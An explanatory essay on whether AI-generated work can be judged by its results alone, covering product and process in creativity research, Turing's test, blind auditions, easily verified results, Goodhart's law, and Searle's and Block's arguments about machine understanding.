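# Can AI work be judged by its results alone? Product, process and understanding in art, mathematics and science

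## What is in dispute when an AI system is judged by its results?

Generative AI systems, such as large language models and image generators, take a request in ordinary words and return finished work: a poem, a picture, a piece of software, a proof, a draft of a research paper. Some of that work now matches or exceeds what skilled people make. Artists, mathematicians, scientists and the people who test AI systems disagree about how to judge it. Some look only at the result, since a correct proof is correct whoever or whatever wrote it. Others want to know how the work was made before they admire it, rely on it or give anyone a prize for it.

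Researchers in computational creativity, who write software that paints, composes or forms mathematical conjectures, were already arguing in the 2000s about whether to judge such software by its results alone, as Jordanous (2016) recounts in *Four PPPPerspectives on computational creativity in theory and in practice*. People on both sides often talk past one another because the word "process" has several meanings, a judge can ask different questions about the same poem, and there is more than one reason to care how the poem was made.

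### Product and process

The product is the finished thing being judged. In *Evaluating Computational Creativity*, Lamb, Brown and Clarke (2018) count theorems, scientific hypotheses, business plans and engineering designs as products, alongside poems and pieces of music. The process is how the product came about. An outcome evaluation is based on the product alone, while a process evaluation also uses evidence about the process.

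"Process" can mean at least four things:

- The internal computation: in a language model, the numerical operations that turn a request into text. Users never see these, and researchers can so far interpret them only in part.
- The recorded steps: the logs, code, drafts and written reasoning that a system leaves behind. The usual name for this stored record is the trace.
- The sources and the human help: the material on which developers trained the system, the documents a user pasted in, and the prompting, choosing and editing that people did along the way.
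- The intention and labour of a maker: what somebody meant to make, and the work they put into making it.

Anyone who asks to see the "process" behind an AI system's work has to say whether they mean its written reasoning, the computation itself, the human contribution or a conscious intention to create. Many current models write out steps before they answer, and readers can easily mistake those steps for the computation. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) describes them as at best a partial and unreliable record of what produced the answer. Human help can be just as hard to trace. *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) points out that some image generators use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt. The picture then follows an instruction that the user did not quite give. Even a complete log would not satisfy the philosophers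 who hold that creating something requires a conscious intention to create it.

Product and process are also two of the four perspectives on creativity that the education researcher Mel Rhodes drew in 1961 from forty definitions of creativity and sixteen of imagination. The other two are the person, meaning the creator and the creator's traits, and the press, meaning the surrounding culture that influences and judges the work. Jordanous prefers "producer" to "person" so that software can fill the role.

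### Three questions about one poem

A judge may want to know whether an object is good, whether the system that made it can make good objects, or who deserves credit for it.

Suppose a woman wants an elegy for her grandfather, a tram driver. She pastes six of his letters into a chatbot and asks for a poem forty times. Thirty-nine of the drafts are dull, but one is very good, and she reads it at the funeral. The mourners are right that the poem is good. Still, this evidence suggests the chatbot is not very good at writing elegies, since only one draft in forty succeeded and a human reader had to spot it. The line everyone remembers came almost word for word from one of the letters, so a fair share of the credit belongs to the grandfather, some to the granddaughter who recognised the right draft, and the rest to the system or the people who built it. If the chatbot had instead written thirty-nine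 good drafts and she had read out the one dull one, the poem would have been poor even though the system was able.

The three questions also require different evidence. A judge can usually decide whether the poem is good by reading it, but needs more than one poem to decide whether the system is able. Pearson and colleagues treat creativity as an ability to produce new and valuable things repeatedly and non-randomly. They would not call a machine creative if it made one painting and then broke down, but they would call a black box creative if it kept producing masterpieces, even if nobody could learn anything about its intentions. An evaluator can therefore learn a lot about a system's ability from results alone, provided that the evaluator sees a fair sample of them. The mourners saw only one poem out of forty, so they could not judge the system's ability.

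Credit is harder to judge from results, because two identical poems can have different histories. Some philosophers assign all the credit for AI work to the people who wrote the algorithms, chose the training data or typed the prompt. Pearson and colleagues object that a typical prompt contributes little and that programmers often do not foresee what their systems will make, though they allow that this may not hold for a small model that one person both builds and prompts. The elegy suggests that the user's share varies a good deal even with a large commercial system, and nobody could work out that share from the finished text.

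Some well-known disagreements look smaller once we separate judging a product from judging its maker. The psychologist Teresa Amabile, whom Pearson and colleagues quote, holds that "judges of creativity shouldn't need to know where a product came from". They counter with a case from the philosopher Berys Gaut, in which someone walking through a studio knocks over some paints, which spill onto a canvas and happen to form a beautiful and original picture. Few people would call that person creative. That seems right, and it counts against using Amabile's rule to judge makers, but not against using it to judge pictures, since the picture is still beautiful.

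Researchers confuse the questions in practice. *Creativity vs quality* (Jordanous, 2018) reports a 2011 survey of 75 programs presented in the literature as creative systems. Developers had discussed how creative the program was in 26 cases, measured only the quality or accuracy of its performance in another 32, and published no evaluation in 16. Ordinary judges also have trouble separating the questions. One participant in a study of how creative several systems were admitted to falling back on how much they liked the output. Jordanous concludes that quality is part of creativity but a poor substitute for it. The survey predates large language models, but the distinction is still needed. *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* (2026) again separates generating creative output from simulating a creative process, and both from the conditions under which people may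 rightly call the machine creative.

### Three reasons to care about process

The process behind a result may matter as evidence of whether the result is correct. Readers trust a reported drug effect less when they learn that the analyst ran twenty statistical tests and published only the one that showed an effect, even though the published table would look the same if the analyst had run only that test.

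How a thing was made may be part of its value. A man may value a scarf his mother knitted more than an identical one from a shop.

Or the process may matter because it brings other benefits. A student who struggles through a set of problems learns some mathematics, even if the teacher throws the answers away.

These are worth keeping separate because they respond differently to improvements in the product or in the means of checking it. Where process serves as evidence, a better check of the product can replace it. A formal proof is written so that a computer program can check every step, and once the program has done so, nobody needs to know the author's habits to believe the theorem. Evidence of process is needed more where products are hard to check, and AI has probably increased that need. Richardson and colleagues give the example of theoretical papers. An empirical paper comes with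 data and methods that readers can examine. A theoretical paper has no comparable record, but writing a clear one used to take a good deal of thought, so the text itself was some evidence of that thought. AI writing tools have weakened that link. Readers who believed they were judging such papers purely by their content may already have been relying on an assumption about process.

Checking the product can't help when the process is part of its value. The shop's scarf passes every test that the mother's scarf passes. Richardson and colleagues hold a strong version of this position and extend it from works to minds. In their view, a proof or a painting is only what survives of a long activity of attempting, failing and revising, and intelligence consists in that activity. This is a philosophical thesis, and someone who cares only whether the bridge will stand has little reason to accept it.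 The examples of scarves and love letters need only a much weaker version, that how something was made can be part of its value.

When doing the work has benefits beyond the product, a better product may even make things worse, because it removes the occasion for doing the work. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers describes trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about eleven. The theorem says that two positive whole-number cubes never add up to another cube, and that the same is true of fourth powers and all higher powers. Gowers wrote down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those differences. He noticed that for *n*th powers, repeating this step always leads to a constant sequence equal to *n*! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*). The attempt produced no proof and was worth nothing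 as a product, but when teachers later introduced him to difference sequences and polynomials, he understood them far better than he would have otherwise.

Richardson and colleagues describe a field experiment that supports the same point. Secondary-school mathematics students with unrestricted access to a generative AI tool solved more practice problems than students without it. After the experimenters took the tool away, those students scored 17% lower than the ones who had never had it. A version of the tool that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm, so the loss seems to depend on which steps the tool takes over. An evaluator who looked only at the practice answers would have ranked the students with unrestricted access above the students who later outscored them.

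### Understanding

Much of the dispute is about whether a system, or a person using one, understands the work. Understanding can be provisionally defined as a grasp of why something is so, which people show by explaining it, applying it to new cases and recognising errors. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU Munich, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that everyone in mathematics has felt the difference between knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why.

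It is contested whether the word "understanding" applies to machines. The word has no agreed and rigorous definition, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes, and a system can qualify on one account and fail on another. For example, language models can often infer that a colleague may not be very good at the job if a referee praises only their punctuality. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the field "remains deeply divided" on whether a model that draws this inference understands what it reads.

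*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) grants these systems a functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but denies them the embodied and experiential understanding that people have. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model's internal computation can also be evidence of understanding. It distinguishes three levels, which are linking the different appearances of a single thing, keeping track of facts about the world, and finding a compact rule that connects facts the model had previously memorised. The working definition above relies on what a judge can test, so it leaves open whether a system could pass all the tests without understanding anything.

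### Colton's division of domains

Whether results are enough to judge a work could depend on the kind of work, as the computer scientist Simon Colton proposed in a position statement, *Creativity versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems*. A listener can enjoy a joke without knowing how anyone came up with it. Scientific discovery is similar, Colton wrote, because the value of a concept or hypothesis can often be measured objectively, whatever process generated it. In visual art, however, a viewer's opinion of a painting depends partly on the effort, experience and creativity that the viewer believes went into it, so a simulated watercolour that software produces in seconds will usually please less than a similar picture that took a trained painter days.

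The full paper, Colton (2008), draws on Colton's experience with two programs he had built. HR formed mathematical concepts and conjectures, and judging it by its output had worked well. The Painting Fool made pictures, and he found that people did not separate a picture from how it was made. He illustrates this with an imaginary exhibition of two paintings that both look like random dots. One artist explains that each dot stands for a friend, with its colour showing a feeling and its position showing closeness. The other says that the dots are random. A visitor decides to buy the painting about friendship but, on returning a week later, cannot tell which it was and buys neither.

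The story is a plausible account of what buyers want, though Jordanous wonders whether it concerns creativity at all or merely appeal. But Colton mostly lists things that viewers *perceive*, and a viewer whom the artist had lied to would value the painting just as highly. Someone who thinks process is part of a work's value would say this viewer was mistaken. Colton went on to suggest a way to describe software's behaviour so that audiences might find it creative.

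Many mathematicians now dispute the scientific half of Colton's division. In September 2026 twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, declared in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for understanding. They worry mostly about the other benefits that the search for proofs has produced, such as trained students and new ideas, and do not deny that a theorem is true however it was found. Gowers agrees that people learn a great deal from problems they fail to solve, but he declined to sign because some mathematicians care most about understanding and others about solving the problem. Mathematicians in the second group could still accept most of what Colton wrote about discoveries.

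## Why judge by results alone?

### Turing's test of performance

The best-known argument for judging a machine by what it does comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he took up the question "Can machines think?" and soon dropped it. He thought it absurd to answer the question by studying how people ordinarily use the words, because that would mean settling it by opinion poll.

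Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would misidentify the players as often as before. Later versions usually ask a judge to tell a machine from a person. An indistinguishability test is any test that a system passes when judges cannot tell its output from a human's.

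Typed conversation in Turing's test hides the machine's workings as well as voices and bodies, so nobody marks the machine down for its inability to "shine in beauty competitions". Turing wanted to admit machines whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked because they had developed them largely by experiment. Large language models fit that description rather well, and an interrogator can question one before anybody has explained how it works.

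Turing also argued from the way we treat other people. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing replied that, by that standard, one could be sure that a machine or a person thinks only by being that machine or person. In practice, people judge others by what they say and do, and follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Someone who concludes from conversation that a colleague thinks therefore needs a reason to reject the same evidence from a machine.

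Turing's argument puts the burden of proof on the doubter, but the doubter has a fairly good reason to treat a machine differently from a colleague. A colleague has the same kind of brain as the person judging, so it is reasonable to infer a similar mind from similar behaviour. A machine might produce that behaviour by a quite different route, perhaps without understanding anything, as the philosopher John Searle later argued with his Chinese room.

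His test is also much harder to pass than one in which a judge reads a single finished poem. Turing compared it to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagined an examiner asking a sonnet-writing machine whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The machine answers that it would not scan. The examiner points out that "a winter's day" would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner sees only output but chooses each question after hearing the last answer, so a machine that had merely stored one good sonnet would soon struggle to answer. An evaluator who looks only at results can therefore still ask for explanations and try new cases.

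Turing meant passing the test to count as evidence that a machine thinks, but he conceded that a thinking machine might fail because its thinking was so unlike a person's.

### Discovery and justification

Turing wrote about judging a thinker, and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach made a similar argument about judging claims. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), he separated the context of discovery, which is how someone came to an idea, from the context of justification, which is the reasons for accepting it. The reasons often come in a different order from the one the discoverer followed.

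The chemist August Kekulé said that he got the idea of benzene as a ring of carbon atoms from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Other chemists could test the idea without considering the daydream, by counting the compounds formed when chlorine replaces hydrogen in benzene. If benzene is a ring with six equivalent positions, there should be only one compound in which chlorine has replaced one hydrogen atom, and exactly three in which it has replaced two.

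The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan credited a goddess with his formulas. Many were correct and astonishing, but some of his claims about prime numbers were false. Both came from the same source, so nobody could have used the source to decide which to believe. It would likewise be a mistake to accept a theorem because it came from a goddess or to reject one because a language model wrote it.

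A claim's origin can still be evidence of whether it is true, even though Reichenbach's distinction shows that origin does not settle the question. Suppose a man reads the time off a stopped clock and happens to be right. A friend who knows that the clock has stopped has no reason to believe him until she looks at her own watch, and after that the clock no longer matters. Whether a judge can ignore a claim's origin therefore depends on whether she can check the claim independently.

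### Judging behind a screen

Knowing where a work came from can also prejudice a judge. Blind judging guards against this by hiding who made the work. Most large American orchestras began holding auditions behind a screen in the 1970s and 1980s. Until then, music directors had long handpicked most players from among the students of a few teachers. Some orchestras rolled out a carpet to muffle the candidates' footsteps. In others, the personnel manager might ask a woman to take off her shoes and then make the footsteps himself.

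Goldin and Rouse (2000), in *Orchestrating Impartiality*, used the records of 309 auditions at eight orchestras to find out whether the screen had helped women. Overall, women did slightly worse, relative to men, in blind rounds than in rounds without a screen. Goldin and Rouse suspected that blind auditions had attracted more less-qualified women, though they could not show this directly. They therefore looked at musicians who had auditioned both with and without a screen. The table gives the share of these musicians' performances after which they advanced or, in the finals, won. It omits preliminaries that led to a semifinal, because only three of those took place without a screen.

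| Round | Women, screen | Women, no screen | Men, screen | Men, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, no semifinal | 28.6% of 112 | 19.3% of 93 | 20.2% of 247 | 22.5% of 187 |
| Semifinal | 38.5% of 65 | 56.8% of 44 | 36.8% of 68 | 29.5% of 44 |
| Final | 23.5% of 17 | 8.7% of 23 | 0% of 12 | 13.3% of 15 |

Goldin and Rouse concluded that the screen raised a woman's chance of getting through certain preliminaries by 50%, presumably because 28.6 is about one and a half times 19.3. They also concluded that it raised her chance of winning a final severalfold, based on four wins in 17 attempts with the screen and two in 23 without it. In the semifinals, the estimated effect was negative. Across all auditions, the estimated gain in her chance of being hired was about one percentage point, which was not statistically significant.

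The 50% figure became famous without the uncertainty around it. The statistician Andrew Gelman, quoted in Hot Air (2019), objected that nobody should put such a number in a conclusion without its standard error, which was large. The columnist Faye Flam accepted part of the criticism in The Japan Times' *Blind auditions help women succeed* (2019), but replied that noisy data do not rule out discrimination. Both points seem right. The study is weak evidence about how much the screen helped, but that would be a poor reason to remove the screen.

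Later studies support blind judging more strongly. *Orchestrating Equality of Opportunities* (Parodi, Périvier and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,339 performances at French orchestras. Juries who could see the players tended to favour the sex more common on the instrument, such as men on the trombone and women on the flute. Players of the less common sex did better behind a screen. An average over all instruments could easily miss this bias, because it favours men on some instruments and women on others.

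The most direct test of whether blinding makes judgments less accurate comes from a neuroscience conference. Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, randomly assigned each of 657 submissions to two reviewers who saw the authors' names and two who did not. Hiding the names shrank the scoring gap between students and more senior authors by over 60%, and the gap between higher- and lower-ranked institutions by about 30%. It had no significant effect on the gap between men and women. The blind scores predicted publication and citations five years later as well as the other scores did. This is a strong result for blind judging, because an author's fame may itself attract citations, which should have given an advantage to the reviewers who saw the names.

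Blind judging is a good model for AI work wherever people are likely to mark a poem or a proof up or down if they learn a machine made it. But the screen hides only who is playing. The jury still hears the whole performance, and Uchida's blind reviewers still read a two-page account of the research. These studies support hiding the maker's identity, but they don't show whether judges would do better or worse without evidence of how the work was done.

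### A result that certifies itself

The number 8051 equals 83 × 97. Anyone can confirm this, since 83 × 100 is 8300 and 8300 − 249 (83 × 3) is 8051. Finding the factors is harder. One person could divide 8051 by each prime number in turn and would succeed at the twenty-third, which is 83. Another might notice that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², and that a difference of two squares always splits into a product, here (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). A third might copy the answer from someone else. The same multiplication confirms the answer whichever way it was found.

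Checking a result can take far less work than finding it. According to a much-repeated story, the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole gave a lecture in 1903 without speaking. He worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1 on the blackboard, then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 and got the same number. He later said that finding the two factors had taken him "three years of Sundays". Some AI results are just as easy to check, including the 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra. Programs such as Lean can check much longer arguments.

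Even so, checking such a result confirms only what the check covers. Multiplying 83 by 97 to check a factorization doesn't show that both numbers are prime. Showing that takes a few more divisions. The multiplication also doesn't show that whoever found the factors could factor another number.

Readers can judge a poem from its text alone, just as they can check a multiplication on the page. For a poem, though, they have no procedure that guarantees agreement, and two good readers may disagree about it for years.

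Statistical findings have almost the opposite problem. Researchers have agreed rules for judging them, but the rules need information that the finding itself may not contain. In the orchestra study, for example, the main table of estimates includes eight tests of whether the screen changed women's chances, and the lowest p-value is 0.042. If the screen made no difference, a single test would produce a result at least this extreme about 4% of the time, but running eight tests gives eight chances of a fluke. Jonatan Pallesen's critique, *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*, corrects for this and gets 0.33, which is almost no evidence of an effect. The correction is cautious, and it was possible only because Goldin and Rouse printed all eight tests. The audition records are confidential, so other researchers cannot simply redo the analysis.

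### When results are enough

Results are enough to show that work is correct when there is a check that only correct work can pass. The factors of 8051 can be checked this way, so the method used to find them is irrelevant to whether they are right. Most products have no such check. For example, a program may pass every test its author wrote and still fail on an input the author never considered.

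Most evaluations of AI systems also aim to predict from a sample of results how a system will do on later work, so the sample has to cover the intended uses. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from the medical-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases. A defender of outcome evaluation can fairly reply that results exposed this failure too, since finding it only required trying the tool on the patients it was meant for, not examining how it worked.

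The remaining danger is that somebody has worked on the score and neglected what it was supposed to measure. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities rely on it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Suppose an examiner notices that longer history essays are usually better, because students who know more have more to write. Length is then a reasonable guide to knowledge. If the examiner starts giving marks for length, students who know very little will learn to pad their essays, and length will become a much worse guide.

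Goodhart's law doesn't apply to a complete check. For example, the only way to do well at factoring 8051 is to find its factors. The law matters more when the measure is more loosely connected to the goal and when people optimize harder for the measure. AI developers optimize hard for their measures, since they routinely train and select systems by their scores.

When a check is incomplete, even an evaluator who wants to judge by results alone needs to know something about the process to decide whether the results can be trusted on their own. An examiner cannot tell from an essay's length whether its author padded it, and a benchmark score does not show whether the developer trained the system on the test questions.

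How easily work can be checked also matters for how well AI can do it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They point out that most evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research use easily verified tasks, on which progress has been rapid. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers.

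METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has found something similar, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article connects the gap to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful results. Developers can readily apply it to mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, but less easily to work where nobody has defined success precisely. If that explanation is right, AI has improved fastest on the work that is easiest to judge by results, and a model's success there is weaker evidence than it seems of how well it will do at open-ended research.

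## Could the same outputs come from a system that understands nothing?

Turing thought that if a machine could converse as well as a person, we should assume it thinks, as we assume other people do. The two best-known objections are thought experiments from around 1980. In each, a system converses sensibly but, according to the philosopher who devised the experiment, understands none of the conversation.

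### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, had in mind a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The programmers had supplied information about what usually happens in restaurants, so the program could work out that the man did not eat the hamburger, even though this is not stated in the story. Some people in AI held that such a program literally understood the story.

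Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined doing the program's job himself. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English. People outside pass in more Chinese, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back, identifying them only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call these symbols answers to questions about Chinese stories. The answers eventually become as good as a native speaker's, and as good as his answers to questions about stories in English. Someone who read only the answers could not tell that he understood the English stories but not the Chinese ones.

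The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning roughly like this:

1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, then anything that runs the program understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program without understanding Chinese.
3. Therefore, running the right program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

In 1984 Searle gave a more general version of the argument. He argued that programs are purely formal, meaning they handle symbols by shape alone, while minds have contents, such as a thought about a hamburger. He claimed that handling symbols by shape is not enough to give them meaning, and concluded that a program is not enough to make a mind. He used the Chinese room to support the claim about meaning.

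### The systems and robot replies

Most critics accept that Searle would not understand Chinese in the room. According to the systems reply, he is only one part of a larger system that includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland similarly argued that a brain understands English even though no single neuron in it does.

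Searle replied that the man could memorise everything, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which Chinese word means hamburger.

This answer assumes that a man must be aware of any understanding that goes on inside him. The philosopher Jack Copeland doubts this, since parts of our brains solve the equations for catching a cricket ball without our knowing anything about them. David Cole, another philosopher, imagines people outside the room asking ordinary questions in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The replies would not describe Searle's height or breakfast. If anyone understands the Chinese, it is apparently someone other than Searle, so his failure to understand it is little evidence that no one does.

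These objections seem to defeat the memorising answer, but they do not show that the system understands. Searle complained that his critics' only reason for thinking it did was that it gave the right answers, and the dispute was about whether right answers are enough.

According to the robot reply, a program shut in a room may understand nothing, but the same program in a robot with a camera and arms could connect the word "hamburger" with hamburgers. Searle replied that the camera would only send the man in the room more symbols. The man could raise the robot's arm by handing out the right symbol without knowing there was a robot.

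The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that Searle's argument rules out only one kind of connection between a symbol and the world, the kind that runs through a man who does not know what he is doing. Some other connection might give the symbols meaning, though Fodor admitted that nobody knew which. Searle also pointed out that anyone who gives the robot reply has abandoned the claim he was attacking, because understanding now depends on contact with the world as well as on a program. That is true, but it matters little to someone who wants to know whether any AI system could understand.

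### Block's lookup table

Searle's argument, if it works, applies to every program. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block made a narrower argument that is harder to reject, against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types.

Block imagines a large, well-funded team of programmers who write down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's remarks make sense, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. When a tester types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations on the list that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the tester responds, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three lines, and it continues this way for the hour. It will reply sensibly to anything the tester types, yet Block says that it "has the intelligence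 of a toaster", since even a clever pun would be one that a programmer had thought of.

Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His brilliant play is no evidence that he is good at chess. Block also thinks the machine would be just as stupid if its list had come into existence by a cosmic accident, without anyone's intelligence behind it, because all it does is look things up.

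The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that the machine is so obviously stupid. If someone had an intelligent program, an automatic procedure could work out all its replies in advance and store them. The result would be Block's table, although nobody had composed the replies. McDermott argues that we should grant this optimised version as much intelligence as we grant the original program. Still, storing the answers seems to change something, since a sailor who reads a logarithm from a printed table has not calculated it, even if the person who compiled the table did.

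### Does it matter that nobody could build the table?

Suppose each of the tester's remarks is 20 words long and uses a vocabulary of only 1,000 words. There are 1,000 choices for each word, so there are 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, possible remarks, and the table needs an entry for each. If each entry took one atom, storing the replies to the tester's first remark would take as many atoms as there are in billions of Earths. Covering a second remark as well would take 10¹²⁰ entries, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

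Most of those remarks are gibberish, but leaving them out doesn't help enough. Block cites an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word English sentences and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The programmers could save a great deal of space by storing just one reply to each remark, but since the tester types half the sentences, that would still leave 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reports that McDermott later calculated about 10²²²⁷⁸ entries for 50 exchanges.

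Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible. He is right, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and an imaginary counterexample can refute a definition. If someone defines a square as a figure with four equal sides, a rhombus refutes the definition, even if nobody has ever drawn one.

Evaluators, however, usually want to know whether a real system that converses well is likely to be intelligent. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts Block's logical point but argues that, on very weak assumptions about what can physically exist, passing Turing's test is statistical proof of a general capacity that does not come from a stored table. He estimates that even a table as big as the universe would run out of replies in under a minute of conversation.

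Block also suggested a trick that would need much less storage than the full table, which was to combine a fairly small set of stored conversations with the methods of ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and turning the user's remarks into questions. He added that people misread sentences, get bored and ramble, so a machine that had to do only as well as most people could have many such lapses and still pass. A language model with a few trillion stored numbers is far too small to contain the full table, so it must produce most of its replies in a way that takes less storage, but it has plenty of room for the answers to a published exam.

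### Every possible case and every tested case

The claim that a system could give the same answers as a person without understanding them has two versions. Searle and Block claim that a system could match a person in *every possible case*, at least within some time limit, and understand nothing. Philosophers still disagree about that. The weaker claim, that a system could match a person in *every case somebody has tested* and understand nothing, is much less controversial. This could happen, for example, if its developer trained it on the test questions.

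A panel with four switches and a lamp shows how much a test can leave open. Each switch is up or down, so there are 2⁴, or 16, possible settings. The lamp is either on or off in each setting, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible rules for when it is on. An electrician tries 12 of the settings. Her results still fit 2⁴, or 16, of these rules, because the lamp could be on or off in each of the four untested settings. For any one untested setting, eight of the remaining rules turn the lamp on and eight leave it off. Without some further assumption, she cannot use her 12 results to predict what the lamp will do there.

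Suppose that she has tried every setting except the four in which the first two switches are both up. The lamp came on whenever one of those two was up, and the other two switches made no difference. She might reasonably look for a simple rule. Only 70 of the 65,536 functions depend on two switches or fewer, and just two of those 70 fit her results. Either the lamp comes on when *at least one* of the first two switches is up, or it comes on when *exactly one* is up, like a staircase light with a switch at each end. Preferring simple functions has cut the possibilities from 16 to two, but those two give opposite results for all four untried settings.

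The preference makes sense because simple functions are rare. If somebody had picked one of the 65,536 functions at random, the chance of the 12 results fitting any of the 70 simple ones would be less than 2%. A fit is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence, although it could be, since whoever wired the panel may have wanted something complicated. Which function counts as simplest also depends on how we describe them. "At least one" is a single basic step for someone building logic circuits, while "exactly one" is easy for someone who counts the raised switches and checks whether the number is odd.

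The electrician can decide between the two rules by trying one more setting or by opening the panel and looking at the wires. Nobody can test an AI system on every possible conversation, so evidence from inside the system is more useful in that case.

More testing also helps if the cases are a fair sample. A system that fails in 1% of cases has only about a 5% chance of passing 300 cases drawn at random (0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049), so 300 passes in a row are good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, at least among cases of the same kind. The electrician's sample was not fair because it left out every setting with both switches up.

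McDermott reports that David Dowe and Alan Hájek would require a program to be of reasonable size as well as pass the test, so that it has to compress its information about the world. A small program that handles far more cases than it could store must be using some regularity. The size requirement rules out Block's table, but a program that meets it may be using a different regularity from the one the tester had in mind.

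### Understanding as broad and flexible competence

Many philosophers think Searle is looking for something beyond what a system can do, and that no such thing exists. Functionalists define a mental state by the job it does, much as a doorstop is anything that holds a door open. On this view, understanding could exist in silicon as well as in neurons. But functionalists care about how a system produces its behaviour, so they can agree with Block that the lookup table understands nothing. Block explains in *Troubles with Functionalism* that functionalists accuse behaviourists of finding minds in things that have none.

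The functionalist Georges Rey argues that Searle's room leaves out most of what a mind does. He describes a system that perceives its surroundings, draws inferences, makes decisions based on its goals and translates sentences into its own internal representations. To explain its behavior, we would have to credit it with the same states we credit to a Chinese speaker.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are entitled to credit something with beliefs and understanding when doing so lets us predict its behaviour, and that there is no deeper fact about whether it really has them. On this view, a system that can discuss an unfamiliar story, cope with odd questions and correct its own mistakes understands, because understanding consists of such abilities. He also thought speed mattered, because a creature that took years to work out a reply could not look after itself. He called the Chinese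 room an "intuition pump", and other critics have suggested that it persuades people partly by slowing the computation down until it no longer looks like thought.

In Shieber's illustration of the disagreement, Searle thinks understanding is like a cold, which a boy can fake to get out of school because having a cold means having the germ as well as the cough. Dennett thinks it is like fluency in Italian. If Pietro has talked to you for an hour in perfect Italian, it would be silly to say that he is only pretending to be fluent.

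The Italian example is persuasive only because we assume that Pietro is not reciting. He is fluent because he could also have coped if you had changed the subject. Dennett seems to have seen the need for a condition like this. When Block presented an early version of his paper at a conference in 1978, Dennett proposed that sensible replies should count as intelligence only if the system avoids an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step multiplies the resources required. Block answered that this was a condition on how the replies are produced, so Dennett had accepted his main point. Dennett had, but the concession was small, because the condition mainly excludes machines that could never exist.

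### What each side would accept as evidence

None of these philosophers would have to rely on a system's own claims about whether it understands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ChatGPT answered in 2024 that it understood English words, but when asked about Searle's argument, it answered that it did not truly understand meaning.

Searle conceded that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to suppose that it had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He would abandon that view if he learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. He thought a Martian or an artefact might also understand if it had the same causal powers as a brain, and he thought it an empirical question which materials could have those powers.

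But Searle gave no test for those powers, so it is hard to see what could count as evidence that a computer has them. His view also makes it puzzling that understanding evolved, because natural selection acts on what animals do, and he allowed that a system without understanding could behave in all the same ways.

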